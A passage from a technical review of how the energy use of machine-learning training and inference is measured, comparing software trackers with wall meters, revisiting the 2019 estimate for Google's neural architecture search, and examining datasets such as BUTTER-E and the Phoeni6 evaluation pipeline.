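| Photographs, three-GPU server | 95% | 90% | 87% | 89% |
| Photographs, personal computer | 88% | 85% | 68% | – |

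Both extremes of the 13 to 102% range come from the one-minute task. On the three-GPU server, that task took 45 seconds and the meter gives one reading a minute, so the 102% is based on a single reading. For the longer task, the range is 60 to 95%. These figures come from individual runs, which the group repeated on some machines to check for consistency.

The ML Emissions Calculator, by contrast, overestimated consumption, giving 1.1 to 4.2 times the meter's value. For the digit task on the eight-GPU server, it gave 38 Wh, which matches eight cards running at 300 W for 57 seconds, while the meter recorded 13 Wh. The GPUs were almost idle, averaging 0.3% of their capacity. The calculator came within 13% of the meter only for the photograph task on the two smaller machines, where the GPUs were more heavily used.

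The percentages for CarbonTracker leave out its multiplier for facility overhead. With the multiplier, CarbonTracker reported 13.3 Wh for the digit task on the eight-GPU server and 2.09 kWh for the photograph task, and the meter recorded 13.0 Wh and 2.10 kWh. These figures are close only because the multiplier, which represents overhead outside the server, happened to add about as much energy as CarbonTracker missed inside it.

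### One program or the whole machine

A difference between a software tool's reading and a wall meter's is an error only if both are meant to measure the same thing. A wall meter measures the energy consumption of the whole machine, while Eco2AI and Experiment-Impact-Tracker are designed to estimate the consumption of a single program, or process.

On a large server, total energy use can be much higher than the energy a program adds. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues left the eight-GPU server idle for 53 seconds, about as long as the digit task takes, and it used 10.95 Wh. With the task running, it used 12.96 Wh. Idle consumption made up 84% of that total, and training added only 2 Wh. Experiment-Impact-Tracker's 1.63 Wh is 13% of the meter's total but about 80% of the added energy. This agreement may be partly luck, because the tool assigns the program a share of each chip's energy according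 to how much of the chip the program uses, without subtracting idle power.

The choice of reference can also change how accurate a tool appears. Rodriguez and colleagues trained four networks on a desktop computer with a smart plug as the meter, and used the plug's total minus the idle energy as their reference. CodeCarbon and CarbonTracker came close to this reference, but both read low against the plug's full total. Neither comparison quite suits CodeCarbon, which counts some idle power but not all of it. With the computer idle, the plug showed 66 W, CodeCarbon 52 W and CarbonTracker 28 W.

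Rodriguez's group suggests that CarbonTracker reads lower than CodeCarbon because it isolates the training program. Bouza Heguerte's group classes CarbonTracker as a machine-level tool, since the counters it reads cover every program on the machine. The idle readings support the machine-level view, because the gap between them seems to come from how the two tools count memory. CodeCarbon's memory rule at the time was 0.375 W per gigabyte, which gives 24 W for the computer's 64 GB, exactly the difference between the idle readings of 52 and 28 W.

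### Shared servers

The distinction matters on shared servers, where several people's programs run on the same processor. RAPL reports the energy of the whole processor, so a machine-level tool attributes every program's energy use to the one job being measured. Suppose a 64-core processor draws 200 W for an hour and one job keeps eight of the cores busy. The counter gives 200 Wh, but the job's share by cores is 25 Wh.

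CodeCarbon's process mode divides the processor's energy among programs according to their processor time. It doesn't divide the GPU's energy, so it attributes all of the card's energy to a job even if other people are using the card.

Renting part of a server causes further errors. Bouza Heguerte's group repeated the digit task using two of the server's eight GPUs and 128 GB of its 512 GB of memory. CodeCarbon's machine mode reported 4.57 Wh, attributing 2.95 Wh, almost two-thirds, to memory and nothing to the processor. The memory figure is about what the old rule gives for the full 512 GB over 56 seconds, so CodeCarbon had counted four times the memory the job had reserved.

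Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, used large language models and much simpler statistical classifiers to sort public comments on a German nuclear-waste site into categories. They ran both on university clusters where RAPL was unavailable, and CodeCarbon overstated the processor energy because it could not separate their processor cores from other users' cores. This inflated the figures for the simple classifiers, which depend mostly on the processor, but hardly affected the language models, which run on GPUs. Even with this bias, the simple classifiers used less energy than every language model, so correcting it would only widen the gap.

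### Ranking models with a biased tool

Many studies only need to rank models by energy use, which a biased tool can still do correctly. If CodeCarbon read exactly 25% low for every model, the ranking would not change. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026), which compares small models that extract information from documents, makes this argument. It acknowledges that CodeCarbon reads 20 to 30% low, but treats the error as consistent and its comparisons as sound.

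That holds for large differences. But if CodeCarbon reads one model 20% low and another 30% low, it can reverse their order when the second uses up to about 14% more energy than the first. Fischer's range therefore can't support a ranking of models whose energy use differs by less than that.

In the follow-up to their nvidia-smi study, Kocher and colleagues tested whether CodeCarbon ranked runs in the same order as the same meter, using 20 networks per experiment. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match, was 0.99 for complete training runs. For single epochs it was 0.99 with one GPU and 0.93 with four. CodeCarbon missed a nearly constant amount of power throughout. The test was favourable to CodeCarbon because all the networks belonged to one family and ran on one machine.

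A constant gap in watts does more damage when running times differ, because a slow run accumulates more missing energy. Bouza Heguerte's group trained the photograph network for ten epochs at three batch sizes on the eight-GPU server:

| Batch size | Running time | Wall meter | CodeCarbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25 min 54 s | 391 Wh | 252 Wh |
| 64 | 16 min 29 s | 280 Wh | 184 Wh |
| 128 | 10 min 30 s | 320 Wh | 246 Wh |

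CodeCarbon ranked the three settings correctly but was inaccurate about the differences between them. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 saved 18% of the energy according to the meter but only 2% according to CodeCarbon, a saving small enough that an engineer might dismiss it as noise.

A static estimate uses the same power for every model on a given card, so it ranks models purely by running time. This ranking is often right. Zschache and Hartwig found that energy closely followed running time across models whose energy use differed by a factor of more than a million. But the ranking can be wrong when a small model is compared with a large one. For example, a small model that draws 214 W for two hours uses 428 Wh, and a large one that draws 534 W for one hour uses 534 Wh. These powers are the two ends of Fischer's range. A static estimate at 300 W gives 600 Wh for the small model and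 300 Wh for the large one, which reverses their order.

Comparisons between a processor and a GPU are the least reliable, because a tool without RAPL reads the GPU's sensor but only estimates the processor's power. With an error between −60% and +190%, a processor job that uses 100 Wh could be reported as anything from 40 to 290 Wh. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline* acknowledges that its figure for the gap between document parsing on a processor and inference on a GPU still contains the error of the processor estimate.

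### Calibration against a meter

Fischer suggests that the tools could include a constant factor to correct their bias. Dividing CodeCarbon's readings by 0.75 would bring Fischer's GPU results within about 7% of the meter, but it would make the results on Bouza Heguerte's three machines 7 to 36% too high, so the factor has to be determined for the machine in use.

*The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a paper on AI in education, proposes a "PUE-equivalent" for local machines, by analogy with the data-centre ratio. A single multiplier would be accurate only near the load at which researchers measured it. CodeCarbon's *RAPL Metrics*, for example, gives readings from a desktop computer with an AMD Threadripper processor. When the computer was idle, the wall meter showed 100 W and CodeCarbon about 40 W, a ratio of 2.5. Under full load, the wall meter showed about 280 W and CodeCarbon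 171 W, a ratio of 1.6.

Two such measurements are enough for a better correction, a straight line through both points:

P(wall) ≈ 45 W + 1.37 × P(CodeCarbon)

For a finished job, the corrected energy is 45 W multiplied by the running time, plus 1.37 times CodeCarbon's figure. The 45 W represents parts with a steady draw, and the factor of 1.37 covers losses and components whose power rises with the load. A third measurement at medium load would show whether the relationship is linear.

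Kocher and colleagues calibrated their server in a similar way. They used the power that the counters missed at idle and under stress as lower and upper limits, replacing CodeCarbon's memory estimate. This cut the largest error from 10.3% to 8.9%. Calibrating with a program that calculates prime numbers, a load closer to the real one, cut it to 6.6%. An administrator can calibrate a server this way without an external meter if the server's own sensors report total power.

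The gain was small because CodeCarbon's errors had been cancelling each other out. Its old rule assigned 750 W to the server's 2,000 GB of memory, while Kocher's group puts the real figure at 12 W. That may be too low because, according to CodeCarbon, RAPL's memory reading covers only the memory controller and not the chips. Either way, the overestimate offset most of the power that CodeCarbon missed in fans, power supplies and other parts. CodeCarbon now estimates memory power from the number of memory modules and assigns at most 126 W on an Intel or AMD machine. This estimate is more realistic, but on this server it would have lowered the total by more than 600 W and made it much less accurate. A laboratory therefore has to recalibrate after updating the software as well as after changing the hardware.

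Calibration corrects a stable bias, but it can't recover power that a GPU sensor failed to sample or separate one user's job from another's. It can also reveal mistakes such as double counting. On the same type of Threadripper processor, two counters each showed 68 W because both were reporting the same total. CodeCarbon added them and reported 137 W, while the plug showed 125 W for the entire computer. CodeCarbon now checks for duplicate counters and keeps only one.

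## Training energy: a corrected estimate and later measurements

Meters and tracking tools work only while a job is running, so if nobody measured a training run at the time, outsiders have to reconstruct its energy use from the published description. The best-known reconstruction is of an automated search for a better translation network, which Google researchers ran in 2018. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that the search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), written by a team that included the people who had run the search, put the figure at 3.2 tonnes.

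Both calculations assume almost the same emissions per kilowatt-hour, so the disagreement is about energy. Strubell's group estimated 656 megawatt-hours (MWh, or thousands of kilowatt-hours), 88 times the 7.5 MWh that Patterson's group calculated.

### The 2019 calculation

A neural architecture search is a program that generates many network designs, trains each for a while and keeps the best. This search started from the Transformer, a widely used design for language tasks, and produced a variant called the Evolved Transformer. Its developers reported that the trials took 979 million training steps in total, each using one batch of examples.

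Strubell and colleagues had no power readings from the search, so they combined figures from several places:

- **Power:** They trained the Transformer on a GPU of their own for up to a day while reading nvidia-smi and RAPL. Scaled up to a server with eight GPUs, this came to 1,515 W.
- **Time:** The Transformer's developers had reported that the large version of the network, Transformer (Big), took 84 hours to complete 300,000 steps on eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. At that speed, 979 million steps take 274,120 hours.
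- **Facility overhead:** They used a PUE of 1.58, the global average for 2018.
- **Emissions:** They used the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

The calculation is then:

274,120 h × 1.515 kW × 1.58 ≈ 656,000 kWh

656,000 kWh × 0.954 lb/kWh ≈ 626,000 lb

### The correction, factor by factor

The arithmetic is right, but the search used much less computation than Strubell's group assumed. To save time and money, Google's researchers had tested each design on a reduced version of the task, using the smaller Transformer (Base) and batches one-eighth the size. Patterson and colleagues first corrected the model and batch sizes, then replaced the assumed hardware and data centre with the real ones.

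| | 2019 estimate | Actual search | Effect on energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network in each trial | Transformer (Big) | Transformer (Base) | 2.3 times too high |
| Batch size | 32,768, on eight GPUs | 4,096, on one chip | 8 times too high |
| Accelerator | P100 | Google's TPU v2 | 3.3 times too high |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 times too high |

The network and the batch size together account for a factor of 18.7. Correcting them reduces the estimate from 656 to about 35 MWh, or from 284 to 15.2 tonnes. This part of the error came from a mistake about what the search had done and does not depend on the hardware.

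The accelerator and the data centre account for the remaining factor of 4.7. Strubell's group had modelled someone running the search on ordinary GPUs in an average data centre, for which 15.2 tonnes is a reasonable estimate. The figure of 3.2 tonnes covers only the emissions from Google's own search.

One of the 2019 assumptions, the power per GPU, was too low. The total of 1,515 W for eight GPUs is 189 W each, including a share of the processor and memory. Patterson's group measured 296 W per P100 when training Transformer (Big), because they counted everything in the rack, including fans, power supplies and the network switch. With that figure, the 2019 method would have given more than 1,000 MWh, so the narrower measurement boundary had offset part of the overestimate.

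The corrected figure is also a calculation. The search used 200 chips for 6.8 days. Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 208 W per chip, including the host, while running this computation, and multiplied that average by the number of chips, the recorded time and the PUE. The result is more reliable than the 2019 estimate because the time comes from records and the power was measured on the right machine running the right program.

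### Records that would have prevented the errors

The developers could have prevented the mistake about computing by stating in a single sentence that the search used about 32,600 hours on TPU v2 chips, with one chip per trial, the base network and a batch size of 4,096. They had published these details, but Patterson's group concede that the information was scattered across several subsections of the paper.

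Strubell and colleagues list training times of about 32,600 hours on one TPU v2 and 274,120 hours on eight P100s. These figures imply that one TPU does the work of 67 P100s, whereas Patterson's group measured a speed-up of 4.3 times for Transformer (Big). The mismatch was a sign of an error. Strubell's team could not convert the TPU hours into energy because they had no public information on how much power the chip drew.

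To get the hardware and data centre right, an outsider would have needed information that only Google could supply, namely the chip's average power under this load and the name of the data centre, whose PUE Google publishes. If Google had published the total energy, nobody would have needed to estimate it from other records.

Many readers also mistook the estimate for the emissions from training one model. Strubell's group listed the search under the heading "Training one model", next to a figure of 192 pounds for training Transformer (Big) once. Press reports then attributed the emissions of the whole search, about equal to the lifetime emissions of five cars, to training a single model. The figure for the search was more than 3,000 times the figure for Transformer (Big). Developers run a search like this once for a type of problem and then reuse the result. Patterson and colleagues calculate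 that using the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a Google chatbot, saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

A follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), reports that emissions estimates for papers that did not publish their own have been wrong by factors of 100 to 100,000, which makes the error in the 2019 estimate small by comparison.

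### BUTTER-E: 40,000 training runs on metered servers

Measurements made during training avoid this kind of reconstruction. With enough of them, researchers can also identify which features of a network determine its energy use. The largest such dataset, BUTTER-E, comes from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, whose servers recorded their power draw once a minute. Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it in *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks*.

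They trained fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. The networks ranged from 32 weights to 33.5 million. They had 2 to 20 layers and came in eight shapes, such as layers of equal width or layers that narrow towards the output. Training used 13 datasets and ran on servers with two Intel processors, some of which also had two NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Only one run used a server at a time, and the server's management chip recorded the power of the whole machine.

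The abstract of the 2024 paper gives 63,527 runs, but the main text gives 41,129. A later technical report with the same title (Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues, 2026) also gives 41,129. The group discarded 906 runs with missing or zero readings or implausible running times, which left 40,223.

The remaining readings still needed correction because the laboratory's servers differ in idle power. Among the CPU-only servers, the difference is as much as 168 W, which adds 605 kJ to an hour-long job. The group therefore adjusted every result to a standard server of each kind. For the trends described below, they also subtracted the energy used to start and end a run. These steps took about 53 seconds on the CPU-only servers and 11 minutes on the GPU servers, long enough to distort the results for small networks.

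The energy used in one epoch rose in proportion to the number of training examples. Dividing the energy by that number gives the energy per example, which can be compared across networks trained on different datasets.

**Network size.** On the GPU servers, the energy per example hardly changed until the network had about a million weights, and then rose roughly in line with the number of weights. Tripp's group attribute this to the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. The V100's main cache holds 6 MiB, enough for about 1.6 million weights. When the weights don't fit, the chip has to fetch them repeatedly from its larger, slower memory, which takes time and energy. The CPUs have more levels of cache, and their energy use rose more gradually.

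On the CPU servers, 20-layer networks used a median of 9.94 millijoules per example, compared with 3.02 for two-layer networks. CPUs were more efficient than GPUs for shallow networks and usually less efficient for deep ones. Across all runs, the median was 6.16 millijoules per example on CPUs and 9.47 on GPUs. The networks were often too small to make good use of a GPU.

The group turned these findings into a formula. Training alternates between a forward pass, which computes the network's predictions, and a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. The energy of one pass is:

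E = fixed overhead + (operations × energy per operation) + (layers × energy per layer) + memory energy

The memory energy is a sum over the blocks of data that the pass uses: the weights, the values passed between layers and the training examples. For the backward pass, it also includes the proposed changes to the weights. Each block adds a fixed amount of energy plus an amount per byte, and both amounts depend on the smallest level of memory that can hold the block.

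The formula matched the measured energy with an average error of 2.7% on GPU servers and 20.2% on CPU servers. The group fitted it to all the runs, so these errors don't measure how well it would predict the energy of new runs. The GPU servers also had high, steady baseline power, which makes their energy easier to predict from running time alone.

A small network uses less energy per example than a large one, but it needs more epochs to learn the same task. Tripp and colleagues compared the energy that networks of different sizes used to reach the same loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. A fairly small network usually needed the fewest arithmetic operations, but measured energy kept falling as networks grew well beyond that size. Energy was lowest when the network's data just filled or slightly exceeded a level of cache, and the size of that data was almost always within a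 factor of two of the cache's capacity.

The exact sizes apply only to this hardware and to simple networks. A modern language model has billions of weights, far too many for any cache, so the flat part of the curve doesn't apply to the model as a whole. Moving data still takes energy, though, and a count of operations leaves that energy out.

### Matching the network to the machine

BUTTER-E covers one type of network on one type of GPU. Del Rey, Cruz and colleagues varied both the network and the machine in *Estimating Deep Learning energy consumption based on model architecture and training environment* (2027, published online in May 2026). They trained five well-known image classifiers to recognise whether a chessboard square was empty or occupied, and repeated each combination 30 times. They used a desktop computer with an NVIDIA RTX 3070 and a university server with the larger RTX 3090.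 They left an older desktop out of the main comparison because its 2 GB of GPU memory was only enough to train the two smallest networks.

The group estimated energy use without a power meter. They read GPU power from nvidia-smi once a second and added 0.375 W for every gigabyte of memory in use. They did not count the processor, the fans or the power supply, so the totals are too low for either machine as a whole. The comparison between the two machines also depends on the errors of two individual sensors.

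The choice of network accounted for 85% of the variation in energy per image, the machine for 8%, and the interaction between the two for almost 7%. The combination that used the least energy, MobileNet V2 on the desktop, used 81% less than the one that used the most, VGG-16 on the same computer. MobileNet V2 was only slightly less accurate, with an average F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for VGG-16. However, telling an empty square from an occupied one is easy, and a harder task might have justified the larger network.

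The interaction was small as a percentage, but it changed the ranking of the networks by energy use. On the desktop, energy rose with the number of operations, but on the server ResNet-50 used less energy than NASNet Mobile, although it performs almost seven times as many operations per image. Every network except VGG-16 used more energy on the server. Del Rey's group suggest that the smaller networks left much of the server's GPU idle while it continued to draw power.

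Settings outside the network also affected energy use. The group varied the image size and batch size on the desktop using a sixth network, Inception V3. Images of 224 × 224 pixels took nearly four times the energy of 75 × 75 images, although they contain about nine times as many pixels. Larger batches used less energy per image because the time they saved outweighed a modest increase in power. On the server, reserving 24 GB of memory for the job instead of 8 GB also reduced the energy, but reserving 32 GB reduced it no further.

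### How well simple estimates matched the readings

Del Rey and colleagues then used the 30% of runs they had set aside to test six ways of estimating the energy of a complete training run. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Method | Basis | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ML Emissions Calculator | GPU power rating × time | 185 kJ |
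| Green Algorithms | Ratings scaled by usage, plus memory and PUE | 160 kJ |
| PRE-E | Energy per epoch, predicted from hardware and network | 59 kJ |
| PRE-P | Average power, predicted from hardware and network | 30 kJ |
| STEP-E | Energy of a few measured epochs | 8 kJ |
| STEP-P | Power during a few measured epochs × time | 5.5 kJ |

The two existing calculators gave the least accurate estimates. Green Algorithms scales the power rating by GPU usage, which overestimated power on the desktop and underestimated it on the server. The usage figure from nvidia-smi is the percentage of time the GPU is doing any work, so a chip with one busy core can show the same usage as a chip with every core busy, even though the two draw very different amounts of power. Some of Green Algorithms' error may also come from its formula including the processor and facility overhead, which the reference readings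 exclude.

The group's STEP methods rely on the regularity of training. In at least 90% of runs, power had settled by the tenth epoch, and measuring five epochs after that point was enough to estimate the run's total energy closely. CarbonTracker can predict a whole run from its first epoch, but on these machines it would often have measured power before it settled.

The PRE methods need no measurement of the new run, but they are fitted to data from earlier runs. The group repeated each combination of settings about 30 times, so most test runs probably used combinations that were also in the fitting data. The methods could be much less accurate for a network or GPU that is not in that data, as the group acknowledge.

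### Why counts of weights and operations predict energy poorly

A network's weights and its floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic steps of its arithmetic) are popular substitutes for energy because a researcher can count them before training starts, without any instrument. The two counts often rank networks differently. For one set of small images, *Energy Efficiency of Training Neural Network Architectures* (Xu, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023) lists 33.6 million weights and 21.3 billion operations for VGG16, but 48.8 million weights and 6.7 billion operations for ResNet50. ResNet50 should therefore use more energy than VGG16 if judged by weights, but less if judged by operations.

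The number of weights says little about how often the network uses them. When Xu's group gave VGG16 images of 48 × 48 pixels instead of 32 × 32, the number of weights stayed the same but the number of operations more than doubled. In some large language models, each token passes through only a small part of the network. Patterson and colleagues give figures for five large models, from which the last column follows by division:

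| Model | Weights (billions) | Operations in training | Energy (MWh) | Energy per operation (trillionths of a joule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 619 | 1.33 × 10²² | 24 | 6.5 |
| T5 | 11 | 4.05 × 10²² | 86 | 7.6 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,500 | 8.22 × 10²² | 179 | 7.8 |
| Meena | 2.6 | 1.12 × 10²³ | 232 | 7.5 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1,287 | 14.8 |

GShard has more than 200 times as many weights as Meena but took about a tenth of the energy to train, because it uses only 0.25% of its weights for each token.

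The number of operations tracks energy more closely here. Google trained GShard, T5, Switch Transformer and Meena on the same type of chip, the TPU v3, and their energy per operation varies by only about 20%. These were long jobs that kept the hardware busy, and the operation counts come from the performance Google measured during training. Under these conditions, the number of operations is a fair guide to energy.

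The guide fails when the hardware changes. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on V100 GPUs, used about twice as much energy per operation. Transformer (Big) is an even clearer example because training it takes the same number of operations on any chip. Patterson's group give 221 kWh for training it on P100s and 40 kWh on TPU v2 chips in the same data centre.

Manufacturers' ratings do not solve this problem, because chips seldom reach their rated speed. GPT-3's training ran at about 20% of the V100's peak speed. The V100 is rated at 1.5 times as many operations per joule as the TPU v3, but in the measurements on large language models, the TPU v3 performed twice as many operations per joule as the V100.

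Even on one type of chip, reducing the number of operations may save less energy than expected. The Evolved Transformer needs 36% fewer operations than Transformer (Big) to reach the same accuracy, but it used only 16% less energy on P100s and 25% less on TPU v2 chips. A chip draws power throughout a job, even when it is waiting for data or the network is too small to occupy all its circuits. An operation count doesn't account for waiting time or unused circuits.

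Mavromatis, Katsaros and Khan (2024), however, support one of these substitutes. In *Computing Within Limits*, they conclude that a model's parameters can predict its total energy accurately. They trained 16 image classifiers on three desktop-class machines, used the same dataset, batch size and other training settings for every network, and subtracted idle energy. These choices favour their result because they remove several of the causes of error that del Rey's group and Tripp's group found.

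### What developers disclose about large models

The figures for Google's four large models combine recorded training times with measured average power. The widely cited 1,287 MWh for GPT-3 also uses measured power, but Patterson and colleagues calculated the running time. OpenAI had published the total number of operations, and it privately told them the speed and power of its GPUs and the PUE of the data centre. The group divided the operations by the speed to obtain the GPU-hours, then multiplied by 330 W and a PUE of 1.10.

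Such detail remains uncommon. Del Rey's group cite a March 2023 survey in which fewer than 1% of the 170,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, came with reported emissions. In their 2026 study, they explain that the AI Energy Score, a rating scheme for models, covers only inference because standardised, verifiable data on training is lacking. Google's 2025 study of the energy per Gemini prompt also left out training. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy use, but not to publish it.

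Outsiders therefore still estimate training energy much as Strubell's group did in 2019. Del Rey and colleagues cite other researchers' estimate of 37,620 tonnes of carbon dioxide for Google's Gemini Ultra, and say that work relies on assumptions about power ratings.

Guessing how much computing took place caused the largest error in the 2019 estimate. Outsiders can avoid this guess if the developer publishes the GPU-hours, but the power each GPU drew remains uncertain. The language model BLOOM took 1.08 million GPU-hours to train, so an error of 100 W per GPU would change its total by 108 MWh, more than the training energy of T5. Del Rey's group propose measuring the average power over a short, representative part of such a run and multiplying it by the run's total time. They have tested this only on small image classifiers, each trained on a single GPU.

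## Phoeni6: a pipeline for comparing image classifiers

An evaluation pipeline turns a measurement procedure into software, so that other people can repeat it without rebuilding it from a written description. *Phoeni6* (Oliveira-Filho, Silva-de-Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source pipeline for neural networks, developed at universities in Brazil and Belgium and tried on two image classifiers, AlexNet and MobileNet. AlexNet, from 2012, was a large advance in accuracy and led to much of the later work on neural networks. MobileNet is a lighter design that needs fewer operations in each layer.

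Phoeni6 has two principles, fair comparison and reproducible results. A comparison is fair if the networks being compared run under the same conditions, so that any difference in energy use comes from the networks. A result is reproducible if another team can repeat the evaluation and get the same answer.

### How the pipeline works

The user first describes an evaluation in a database, listing the networks, the images, the device and the power counter to read. A manager program then starts the other programs in order. The group divide the work into eleven steps, with cooling and warm-up as part of step 8:

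| Stage | What happens (step numbers) | Source of variation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The user enters the device and the images in the database (1, 4) | Doubt about which card, counter and files produced a figure |
| Containers | The user packages each program with its libraries and installs it (2, 3) | Different software versions |
| Configuration | The database stores the network's answers, the settings and any changes to the network, images or hardware (5–7) | Unrecorded changes to settings |
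| Cooling and warm-up | The manager checks the card's standby power and runs the network before measuring (8) | Temperature, start-up work and other programs on the card |
| Execution | The manager runs the saved configuration (8) | Operator mistakes, such as a missed repetition |
| Collection | A collector program logs the power and sends it to the database (9, 10) | Different log formats and reading intervals |
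| Calculation | The database server adds up power over time (11) | Different formulas |

A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, so that the program runs the same way on different computers. Phoeni6 keeps the network and the power-reading program in separate containers, so a user can replace one without changing the other. However, a container can't standardise the GPU's driver, which belongs to the host computer. Yang and colleagues found that the driver version can change how much time an nvidia-smi reading covers, so two laboratories with identical containers could log different power for the same job.

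Phoeni6 includes cooling and warm-up steps because a chip's power draw changes as it heats up, by an amount that differs between devices. The pipeline stores a standby power for each card, which was 32 W in the first experiment. If the card draws more than this before a run, it may not have settled yet, or another program may be using it. After the cooling step, the pipeline warms up the card by running the network on images that do not count towards the result. Oliveira-Filho's group found that these warm-up runs used slightly more energy than later ones.

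Phoeni6 calculates energy by adding up the nvidia-smi readings over time. The total includes the card's idle power but excludes the processor, the memory and the rest of the computer.

### Image size and the gap between the networks

For the first experiment, both networks classified 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Phoeni6 kept the 22,948 photographs for which both networks gave the same answer. It made 99 smaller versions of each, and each network classified every version 100 times, or about 229 million classifications per network. The first 50 of each 100 runs were warm-up. To save disk space, the pipeline created the smaller versions as it needed them.

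| Images | AlexNet: median (standard deviation) | MobileNet: median (standard deviation) | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 (0.18) | 0.45 (0.09) | 6.25% |
| Original and resized | 0.43 (0.22) | 0.42 (0.08) | 2.32% |

The group give no unit for these values, but their formula produces joules, and the values are plausible for one classification. They describe the combined set as 45,896 images, twice the number of originals, so the lower row apparently includes only one smaller version of each photograph.

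The percentages look more precise than they are, because the group calculated them from medians rounded to two decimal places. Medians that round to 0.43 and 0.42 could be almost equal or differ by nearly 5%. For the original images, the gap could be between 4% and 8%.

Both gaps are also close to or below the GPU sensor's error of about ±5%. The group registered only one GPU for the experiment, so this error affects both networks equally and matters less when comparing them. A second laboratory with two cards could get a different ranking, though. If it ran AlexNet on a card whose sensor reads 5% low and MobileNet on one whose sensor reads 5% high, it would record about 0.46 for AlexNet and 0.47 for MobileNet.

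The standard deviations are three to six times the gap for the original images, but most of this spread is real variation between photographs. Energy correlates with the number of pixels at 0.98 for AlexNet and 0.86 for MobileNet. With almost 23,000 photographs, the random error in an average is about 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.03.

Repetition doesn't remove systematic errors, however, and the sensor's timing could cause one. The card was probably a GTX TITAN Z, from NVIDIA's Kepler generation. Yang's group found that the reported power on Kepler cards climbs for about 200 ms after a load starts. The fifty warm-up classifications use 24 J at 0.48 J each, which takes about a quarter of a second at 100 W. If the card rests between sets of 100 runs, the warm-up lasts only about as long as the sensor's delay, and some readings could still be too low when measurement begins.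 The error would be larger for whichever network finishes sooner. The warm-up would also be too short to bring the chip to a steady temperature, so it would mostly remove the effects of starting the software.

**The ranking depends on the size of the photograph.** Oliveira-Filho's group conclude that MobileNet uses less energy whether the images are original or resized. But they also fitted a straight line to each network's results, and the two lines cross. With S as the image size in millions of pixels, the lines for the original images are:

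AlexNet: E ≈ 0.364 + 0.583 × S

MobileNet: E ≈ 0.407 + 0.207 × S

The formulas for AlexNet and MobileNet give equal values at about 114,000 pixels, or a 338 × 338 image. For a photograph of 500 × 375 pixels, they give 0.47 for AlexNet and 0.45 for MobileNet. At 224 × 224, they give 0.39 and 0.42, so AlexNet uses about 6% less energy. When the group included the resized images, the crossing point moved to about 71,000 pixels, so AlexNet still uses less energy at 224 × 224.

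The group attribute AlexNet's steeper line to its architecture. This explanation is doubtful, because AlexNet's last layers accept only a fixed number of values. Software has to resize every photograph to the same dimensions first, so the network does the same arithmetic for a large photograph as for a small one. The extra energy more likely comes from opening, decoding and resizing the image.

Preparing the images should add the same energy for both networks if they use the same code, but AlexNet's line is 2.8 times as steep as MobileNet's. The two containers may have prepared the images differently, or the GPU may have drawn more power while waiting for AlexNet's images. If the preparation code differed, the experiment compared that code as well as the networks. Running both networks with the same preparation code would show whether the code caused the difference in slope.

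Shrinking the images was a poor way to save energy. Saving about 5% required removing 55% of the pixels for AlexNet and 70% for MobileNet, which reduced accuracy by about 18% and 28% respectively. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) reports a similar result for running time on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a built-in GPU. Reducing the input from 224 to 80 pixels on each side cut the pixel count almost eightfold but saved only 13.5% of the time. At the larger size, preparing the image took 5.98 ms and running the network took only 1.43 ms. Preparation took almost as long at the smaller size.

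### File formats and image decoding

The second experiment used 50,000 ImageNet photographs in three file formats. JPG files are small because they discard some detail. PNG files are compressed without loss, and BMP files store plain pixel values. On average, classifying a PNG took 15% more energy than classifying a JPG with AlexNet and 10% more with MobileNet. Classifying a BMP took about 20% less than a JPG.

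The photographs were originally JPGs, and converting them to PNG or BMP does not alter the picture. The network therefore does the same arithmetic on the same numbers for all three formats, and any difference in energy must come from reading and decoding the files.

The main processor usually prepares the images. In *Beyond Inference* (2024), AbouElhamayed, Balle and colleagues timed each stage of image classification on a workstation with an RTX 4090. When the processor prepared the images, preparation took up to 56% of the total time for a 500 × 375 photograph and up to 97% for one of 3564 × 2880 pixels. The network received a 224 × 224 image in every case. *Accelerating Data Preprocessing for Efficient Vision Model Inference on Jetson Edge Device* (2026) reports that decoding alone took 53% of preparation time for images of 480 × 320 pixels and 87% for images of 3840 × 2160. Preparation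 can also use a lot of energy. In *Jointly Optimizing Preprocessing and Inference for DNN-based Visual Analytics* (2020), it needed more power than the network when a cloud server with a T4 GPU ran ResNet-50.

A GPU counter cannot read the processor's energy. It registers decoding only indirectly, because the GPU continues to draw power while it waits for the next image. In the following invented example, the processor takes 2 ms to decode a JPG and 4 ms to decode a PNG:

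| | JPG | PNG |
|---|---|---|
| GPU runs the network (100 W for 3 ms) | 0.30 J | 0.30 J |
| GPU waits for the image (40 W) | 0.08 J | 0.16 J |
| **Total on the GPU counter** | **0.38 J** | **0.46 J** |
| Processor decodes the image (50 W) | 0.10 J | 0.20 J |
| **Total with decoding** | **0.48 J** | **0.66 J** |

The PNG uses 21% more energy as measured by the GPU counter, and 38% more when the processor's decoding is included. If the pipeline subtracted 40 W of idle power, the GPU counter would show no difference.

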